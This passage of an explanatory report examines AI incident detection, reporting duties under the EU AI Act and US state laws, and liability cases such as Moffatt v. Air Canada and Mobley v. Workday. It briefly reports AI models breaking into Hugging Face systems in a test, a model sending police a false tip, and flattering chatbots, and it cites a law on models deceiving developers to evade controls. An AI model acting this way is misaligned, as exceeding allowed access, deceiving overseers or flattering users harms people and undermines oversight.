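Waymo owns and operates all the cars it recalled, so it is both vendor and buyer. It could update the whole fleet in 12 days without persuading any customer to install the update. On 5 November it wrote to Austin ISD that it had made software updates. The district replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since that letter. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo declined.

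Those five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed, because the last was on 14 November, three days before the update reached every car. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports a violation on 1 December, which is much stronger evidence. Waymo filed the recall nine days later. Koopman counts the recall as another failed repair, but its stated remedy for the 3,067 vehicles is the November update, which they already had.

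On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The human check had failed, and correcting how the car predicts a bus's movements would not have prevented that failure. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

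#### Are the cars worse than people?

In January, Waymo responded to the criticism by saying that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. But a car could have an excellent crash record and still routinely pass school buses.

Koopman tries to compare Waymo's ticket rate with that of human drivers. By January the district had issued more than 7,000 tickets, 24 of them to Waymo. Waymo has a fleet of about 200 cars, so it received 12 tickets per 100 cars, compared with roughly one per 100 human drivers. But a taxi that works all day meets more school buses than a private car does. If it meets 12 times as many, the two rates per encounter are about the same. Waymo is probably the only organisation that could work out the true ratio.

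Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend. About 98% of people ticketed that semester did not get a second ticket. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, very few would get two even if they had learned nothing from the first. A better reason for concern is that Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one car can recur throughout the fleet until the company corrects it.

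#### The outcome in 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update.

The update may still have helped. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA could count incidents for much longer afterwards. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the two months before the fix and 18 in the six months after it. Then 60% came after the fix, even though the monthly rate had halved. The real numbers are not public, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential.

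Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the company can be cited only when a camera or police officer catches the car. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate, and the NTSB was still investigating in November.

### What makes a failure likely to be noticed

Whether a failure is noticed depends most on whether its harm is visible. Waymo reported the collision in Santa Monica within hours, but its engineers took until October to identify a fault that had been widely deployed since mid-September and had injured nobody. A missed cancer may cause far more harm than either and go unreported, because the harm comes later and has other possible causes.

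Independent observers help detect failures when the harm is less obvious. The cameras in Austin belonged to the school district, which had no commercial reason to play down what they recorded. Koopman suspects that the same violations went unseen where buses have no cameras. But someone also has to examine the recordings. Waymo's 19 tickets were less than 0.3% of the roughly 6,700 the district had mailed by then, so they would hardly have affected the total. Sorting the tickets by vehicle owner each week would have exposed the pattern without prompting from Atlanta.

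An investigator also needs to know how often a failure could have occurred to judge whether it is becoming more common. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. With those counts, NHTSA could compare violations per encounter before and after the update, even though the two periods differed in length and the fleet had grown. NHTSA also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident, which researchers relying on news reports can only infer.

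A duty to report gets information to people who can act on it, but only about the events it covers. The crash order did not cover the school bus violations, so NHTSA learned of them from the news. Once the agency opened an investigation, it could demand records and video, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for refusing. AI-specific laws create further duties, but most AI products have no equivalent of the crash order.

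Without such a duty, even a credible complaint can take a long time to have an effect. In late 2025, Austin police were telling Waymo at monthly meetings that its cars sometimes failed to follow officers' directions when the light was green. About a year later, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over a similar problem, their failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

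## What AI laws require vendors and buyers to monitor and report

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious harm, as the American crash order does for driverless cars. It also requires vendors to look for problems after sale and buyers to monitor the systems they use. These duties cover only "high-risk" systems, and they have had little effect so far because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define that category.

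A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates for safety, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws. A system can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Annex III lists these uses, which include filtering job applications, marking students' work, scoring people's credit and deciding who receives public benefits. Writing code is not on the list, so the Act would not have required a report of the PocketOS deletion, even with every rule in force. The Act leaves cars to separate EU legislation.

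### The vendor's duties

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended law. Article 72 requires vendors to carry out post-market monitoring, which means actively collecting and analyzing data on how a product performs for as long as it is in use. The data can come from buyers or other sources, and vendors must check that the product still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also study how the product interacts with other AI systems. Vendors must include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation, which authorities can inspect.

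Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risk, but it does not specify what to measure, how often, or how large a fall in accuracy should lead to an investigation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was due to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. It explains that vendors will have more freedom to design monitoring that suits their organisation. But buyers may then be unable to compare results from vendors of similar products.

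Article 73 covers serious incidents. A serious incident is an event or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The vendor must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the vendor establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the final deadlines.

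| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" of EU law | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |

These periods begin when the vendor or, "where applicable", the buyer becomes aware of the incident, so they do not limit the detection lag. If a fault runs for a year before anyone connects it with a patient's injury, a report two weeks later is still on time. A vendor that monitors badly will learn of fewer incidents and have fewer to report, so the vague wording of Article 72 also weakens Article 73.

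A vendor that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could obscure the cause. A vendor that wants to restore an earlier version quickly should therefore save the faulty one and its logs. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

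The definition of a serious incident covers sudden events better than slow ones. Suppose a faulty credit scorecard rejects 2,000 reliable borrowers, none of whom suffers serious harm. The vendor then has to report the fault only if it broke rules on fundamental rights, for instance by discriminating against an ethnic group.

The European Commission does not appear to have published final guidance on where these lines fall, although the Act required it by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*), and the consultation closed on 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The Commission later still listed the guidance as under preparation, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The draft shows the Commission's thinking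 at the time, but it may change.

### The buyer's duties

Article 26 gives the buyer of a high-risk system its own duties:

1. Follow the vendor's instructions, and appoint people with the training and authority to oversee the system.
2. Make sure that any input data the buyer controls is relevant and representative.
3. Monitor the system as the instructions describe, and pass relevant information to the vendor.
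4. Keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
5. If using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, tell the vendor or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using it.
6. After a serious incident, tell the vendor immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority.

If the buyer cannot reach the vendor, it takes over the duty to report under Article 73.

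A buyer's monitoring duty under Article 26 depends heavily on the vendor's instructions. If the instructions do not mention comparing outputs with outcomes, a buyer could argue that it need not do so. Many American hospitals do not consistently check their predictive models on their own patients, and a European hospital with poor instructions might do little more than that and still comply.

Six months of logs may also be too little. A lender usually waits 12 months to learn whether a customer has defaulted, so if it kept logs for only six months, it would delete the record of a decision before it could tell whether the decision was right. The Act does require a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which should mean more than a year for a credit scorecard. When the vendor hosts the system, the buyer may not control any logs. Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for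 logs that the vendor controls, but a buyer that wants to investigate a complaint still needs access to them.

Buyers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them, which should prompt more complaints.

### When a buyer takes on the vendor's duties

Under Article 25, a buyer legally becomes the vendor if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the vendor's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose.

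A buyer can easily change a system's purpose by accident. A company that buys a general chatbot to draft letters and then uses it to rank job applicants has arguably become the vendor of a high-risk hiring system. It would then have to produce the monitoring plan, technical documentation and incident reports, even though it knows almost nothing about how the model works.

The original vendor must normally help the buyer by handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It does not have to help if it has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can say this in its terms of use, and a buyer who makes the change anyway then has a vendor's duties without a right to the original vendor's help.

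Whether an adjustment counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the vendor planned for it. If the vendor expects each hospital to retrain the model on its own patients' data, and assessed the product on that basis, a hospital that does so probably remains a buyer. If the original assessment assumed a fixed model, the same retraining could make the hospital the vendor.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the vendor of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including the model. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. This should help an application vendor whose product fails because of a fault in another company's model.

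### Why the duties have little effect yet

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73, on the vendor's monitoring and reports |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the uses in Annex III, including the buyer's duties |
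| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The legislators postponed the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk because, they said, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the dates for Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* records both as applicable since August 2026. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An authority would therefore find it hard to penalise a vendor now for failing to report.

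Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same system, so a vendor that sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

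AI vendors update their products so often that many will lose this exemption, but it is unclear which updates would end it. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, meaning a change that the vendor did not foresee in its original assessment. An older system may never have had such an assessment. A vendor that replaced the underlying model could say that it had always planned to, and the buyer would struggle to prove otherwise. The rule also gives vendors a reason to put off redesigning an old product, even when a redesign would make it safer.

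### Reports to the AI Office

The amendment also changed where some reports go. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises systems whose vendor, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside them. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Under Article 75(1a), vendors of high-risk systems in these two categories report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with the same deadlines. National authorities still supervise several areas, including AI in critical infrastructure and in regulated products.

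National authorities still supervise most buyers of these systems in the European Union, so the vendor's and buyer's reports on the same incident may go to different authorities. Suppose a system harms someone in Portugal and its American vendor has its legal representative in Ireland. The vendor reports to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the Irish authority. The Portuguese authority hears directly only from the buyer. If the buyer has not noticed the incident, the Portuguese authority depends on the AI Office or the Irish authority to pass on the information, but Article 75(1a) does not explicitly require either to do so.

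The AI Office can do more than collect reports. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments.

### The largest general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The duty applies whether or not anyone uses the model for a high-risk purpose, so the postponement did not affect it.

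A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for developers to report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these match the deadlines in Article 73, with an additional five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model. Under the code, the developer must also send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that does not follow the code must show that it complies in some other way.

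The best-known report so far concerns the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the event publicly and reported it to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required the report but may not require one for similar incidents in the future. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required this report.

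The Act's text offers some support for both sides. It excludes testing done before a product reaches the market, and it defines a serious incident as something that an AI *system* causes, which does not clearly cover a model in a laboratory. But Article 55 also obliges developers to manage systemic risks that arise during development, and it would be odd if they did not have to report damage caused by such a risk. The same uncertainty would apply to an incident like the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, which also happened during a company's own test.

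*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a news report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information than they had chosen to send. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The reports it had already received probably did not give a full count of incidents, since it had to ask for one.

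### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws resemble the EU's rules for the largest models more than its rules for high-risk systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

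- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

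A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute in particular ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or evading control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit could reveal incidents that a company failed to recognise or report,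 which a reporting duty alone cannot do.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Vendor; buyer tells vendor and authority | Serious incident, including a single death | 2 to 15 days |
| EU, largest models | Model developer | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| California | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
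| New York | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, but it matters only for events the law covers. None of the three state laws requires ordinary buyers, such as hospitals and schools, to report anything. Nor is a vendor covered just because its product makes dangerous mistakes.

### One death under two sets of rules

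Suppose a public ambulance service buys a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Annex III lists this use, so the system is high-risk. The vendor first puts it on the market in January 2028, after the new rules begin to apply. On 1 March an update makes it rank some heart attacks as minor complaints. On 10 March a caller dies after waiting too long for an ambulance. Nobody suspects the software until 22 March, when a doctor reviewing old calls notices the pattern.

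| Date | Event | Duty under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Fault begins | The vendor and the buyer should be monitoring |
| 10 March | First known harm | No report yet if nobody suspects the system |
| 22 March | Detection | The service stops using the system and immediately tells the vendor, then the authority |
| By 1 April | Notification | The vendor reports the death to the authority |
| No fixed date | Fix | The vendor must take corrective action immediately |

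If the vendor reports on the last permitted day, the authority has until 8 April to act, 38 days after the fault began. The law sets time limits for only the last 17 of those days. Better monitoring could save up to three weeks, whereas cutting the vendor's deadline from ten days to three would save one week.

The vendor could dispute when the ten days began. The service knew on 10 March that a caller had died, but nobody suspected until 22 March that the AI system had contributed, which is what makes a death a serious incident. The later date seems the better reading, although it means a service can benefit from being slow to investigate a death.

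Stopping the system could also be dangerous if staff no longer know how to rank calls themselves. The service needs a manual procedure that its staff have practised, or an earlier version of the system that it can restore at once.

Small changes to the facts alter the result. If the service had bought a general chatbot and set it to rank calls, it would probably count as the vendor and have to file the full report itself. If the vendor had first sold the system in 2026 and not significantly changed it, the EU duties would not apply until August 2030. If the death occurred today, Article 73 would have no practical effect, but the developer of a large model used in the system might still have to report under Article 55 if it learned of the death and the model's part in it.

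Under California's SB 53, the same death would almost certainly not require a report. The law's reporting duty falls on developers of frontier models. The ambulance service is a buyer, and a company that makes dispatch software is unlikely to have trained such a model. Even if it had, ranking a call wrongly involves neither loss of control nor theft of the model, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. California wrote the law to deal with extreme risks, not to create a general duty to report AI accidents.

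### How a reporting system should work

Lawmakers who want to close such gaps disagree about whether reports should be compulsory, who should see them and whether they should include near misses. Aviation is the usual model. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and dangerous situations to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA generally does not fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if that person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and aircraft operators have a separate legal duty to report accidents.

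The case for voluntary, confidential reporting is that people describe their own mistakes more fully when they do not expect punishment. A compulsory report goes to a body that may fine the company, so lawyers will probably check every sentence and admit as little as possible. According to Freshfields, the EU's draft guidance lists early warning and accountability among the purposes of the reports. These purposes can conflict, because a company that fears blame has a reason to delay its report until it is sure of the cause.

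Aviation encourages pilots to report mistakes by waiving penalties and removing names, but this may not work for AI. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, and most people who build or use AI systems have no licence to lose. Many AI mistakes also break no specific rule, so there is no penalty for a regulator to waive. Removing names works when thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but if only three companies sell dispatch software, a description of the fault may identify the vendor. Pilots also usually know when something has gone wrong, while an ambulance dispatcher may not realise that the software has wrongly marked a call as minor.

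Voluntary reporting also makes the most careful companies look the worst. Suppose two vendors each have 100 faults a year. One finds and reports 60, while the other finds ten and reports five. If buyers see only the number of reports, they will prefer the second vendor. A legal duty to report reduces this problem only if the authority can check for missing reports, by inspecting logs or hearing from buyers separately. The EU provides such a check by requiring buyers to notify the authority as well as the vendor, but the American state laws place no equivalent duty on buyers.

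Publishing incident reports would help other buyers. If one ambulance service discovers that an update misranks heart attacks, 50 others using the same product need to know that day. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, reports go to an authority and then to the Commission, but neither has to publish them. Article 20 requires a vendor to inform its other buyers when it corrects, withdraws or disables a system that breaks the Act, so some other buyers will find out, but only if the vendor accepts that it was at fault. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027, so the first has yet to appear.

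Some details in a report may need to stay private, such as a patient's medical history or a weakness that an attacker could use. The authority could still publish the product's name, the affected version, the kind of failure and what buyers should do, and keep the rest confidential. Vendors may object that an early notice could harm the reputation of a product that turns out not to be at fault. Marking the notice as provisional would reduce that harm, though some might remain.

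The EU and California laws both require reports of some dangers before anyone is hurt. The EU does not count a near miss as a serious incident, but a buyer who finds that normal use of a system may endanger people must still notify the authority. In the dispatch example, the service would have had this duty if the doctor had noticed the pattern before the caller died. California's rule on models that deceive their developers also applies when nobody has been injured.

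Requiring a full report of every near miss would overwhelm the authorities. If Baltimore County's gun detection software made three false detections a day, one buyer would file 540 reports in a 180-day school year, most of them about harmless objects that staff dismissed within seconds. The vendor could instead report the number of false detections and images checked each month, and write a full report only when a mistake got past the people meant to catch it. The authorities could use the monthly figures to see whether the error rate was rising, and the full reports would cover cases like Kenwood, where the cancellation did not stop the police.

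## Who is liable to people who are harmed

To get compensation, a person who was harmed usually has to bring a claim against the buyer, the vendor or both, because a report to an authority does not provide it. In a negligence claim, the court considers whether the defendant took reasonable care, while in a product liability claim it considers whether the product was defective, so a maker can be liable even if it was careful.

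### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, a person generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant did less than a reasonable organisation would have, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. One accident can support claims against several parties. If a model misses a patient's sepsis, the patient could argue that the hospital should have tested the model on its own patients, and that the vendor should have warned the hospital that the model's accuracy varied from place to place.

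In a product liability claim, the injured person has to identify a defect but does not have to prove carelessness. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, much as happened with Claude in 2025, when faulty servers running the right model gave bad answers. A design defect is an unsafe design, so every copy shares the flaw. The mix of reward signals behind the flattering version of GPT-4o would be a design defect. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they need to know about.

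In many US states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. This takes much the same evidence as a negligence claim, even though product liability is described as strict. American courts also generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses, so a firm that missed a legal deadline because of a chatbot's mistake would need to bring a different kind of claim.

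### A buyer answers for its chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied on 17 November, but the airline refused a refund, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

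Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The customer therefore detected the fault, about three months after the first known harm. The decision does not record when the fault began or when Air Canada fixed it.

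Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link. The tribunal said that customers have no reason to know which part of a website is accurate and should not have to check one part against another.

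The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Business Law Today points out that the Air Canada ruling came from a tribunal, not a court. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its rulings do not bind courts. It also had little evidence of how much care Air Canada had taken, because the airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. A buyer that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, monitored it regularly and corrected errors quickly would have a better defence to a negligence claim, though a chatbot that contradicts the company's own published policy would still be hard to excuse.

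The outcome of the case also depended on whose chatbot it was. Moffatt reasonably relied on Air Canada's chatbot for the airline's own policy. Inland Fireworks relied on ChatGPT for the address of a government body unconnected to ChatGPT, and the commissioner held the firm responsible for not checking the address.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

Air Canada published the chatbot's answer on its own website. A vendor whose software helps other companies make decisions can more plausibly argue that the decisions are not its own. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, is testing that argument.

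In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a vendor of human resources software, but not the employers he had applied to. Mobley is an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that none of them hired him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

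His claim relies on American laws against employment discrimination, rather than on negligence or product liability. These laws allow claims for "disparate impact", meaning that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended this. The laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither.

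In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Her order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), reasons as follows:

1. The laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional functions of an employer.
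3. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated these functions to software that recommends some candidates and rejects others.
4. What matters is the function that the employer delegated, not whether a person or a program carries it out.

Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Lin held that the company had raised this argument too late and that it was also wrong. At the hearing, she had described a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without agent liability, it appeared nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that situation.

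The theory might not cover a program that only removes applicants without a required driving licence, because Lin distinguished Workday's alleged role from software that applies an employer's own criteria "in a rote way". The theory also depends on the wording of employment laws, so it would not automatically make the vendor of a sepsis model liable as a hospital's agent.

Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case, records the rulings up to the end of 2025. Several more followed in 2026.

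| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2024 | Lin dismisses the first complaint but lets Mobley amend it |
| 12 July 2024 | The agent theory goes ahead; Lin dismisses the employment agency theory and the claims of intentional discrimination |
| 16 May 2025 | Lin provisionally allows a nationwide group claim for age discrimination |
| July 2025 | The group includes people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired |
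| 2026 | Lin rejects the argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims about age |
| 22 June 2026 | Claims under California law go ahead |
| By 7 July 2026 | Lin refuses Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim |

The ruling on age claims could be overturned on a later appeal. HR Dive reports that Workday argues the federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits have held that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin instead followed a 2017 decision from her own district. She has decided only that the claim can continue for now. She refused the immediate appeal because it would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

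The June 2026 ruling matters most to other vendors. Workday had argued that its liability under California law depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that Lin, following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. A vendor could therefore be liable even if the employer is not. She also held that a company running its tools from California can be liable there to applicants who live elsewhere.

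By September 2026 the applicants were seeking a class action, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the class action and asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

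Federal agencies are unlikely to settle the question first, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in April 2025 to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue.

### When an AI application counts as a product

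American product liability law developed around physical goods, and vendors have argued that software is a service or a form of speech rather than a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the company that made Character A.I., an app in which users talk to chatbots that play characters. She alleged that her 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming addicted to the app.

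On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and let the rest of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). It held that the app was a product so long as the alleged defect came from its design and not from the ideas or expressions in it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Although the chatbots' words may have done the harm, the court reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

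The family settled, and the court closed the case in January 2026, according to *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (Mealey's, 2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. But *Product Liability and Safety* (Chambers, 2026) describes the ruling as extending to chatbots the approach courts had already taken to social media, which is to look at how the software functions.

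Courts will find it hard to separate design from expression in language models, because almost every harmful output consists of words. If a chatbot flatters a user into a dangerous decision, the flattery is expression, but the training that rewarded it is a design choice. A lawyer could attribute nearly any bad answer to training. The exception for expression would have little effect if courts accepted that argument, and could exclude most claims about chatbots if they rejected it.

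### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) establishes that software is a product. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers AI systems whether they run on the customer's device or on the vendor's servers, but not free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

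A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from something within the maker's control, either an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A vendor is therefore liable if its update makes a safe system dangerous.

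A vendor can still defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Showing that the vendor itself did not know of the defect is not enough. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, the vendor might argue that no practical test could have found it. An injured person could reply that a larger test, or monitoring after sale, would have found it.

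#### Who can claim, and from whom

Only individuals, not companies, can claim for damage they suffer. Heirs can take over an injured person's claim. Claimants can claim against the maker of the product and the maker of a defective component, so a model developer can be liable alongside the application vendor that built its model into a product. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from its importer or authorised representative. A buyer that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others counts as its maker.

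The damage covered is death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. The recitals also rule out claims based only on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy.

| Harm in the EU, under the new rules | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
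|---|---|
| A defective driverless car injures a child | Yes |
| A defective scan-reading program misses a treatable cancer | Yes, if the delay harmed the patient |
| An agent deletes a person's family photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No: the victim is a company and the data is professional |
| A chatbot gives a passenger the wrong refund rule | No: the loss is purely financial |
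| A hiring system rejects older applicants | No: the harm is discrimination |

PocketOS, Moffatt and Mobley would therefore all have to rely on other laws. A business buyer has to recover its own losses mainly through its contract with the vendor. But if a defective system injures a customer, the vendor cannot use a contract to limit what it owes that customer.

#### How the directive eases proof

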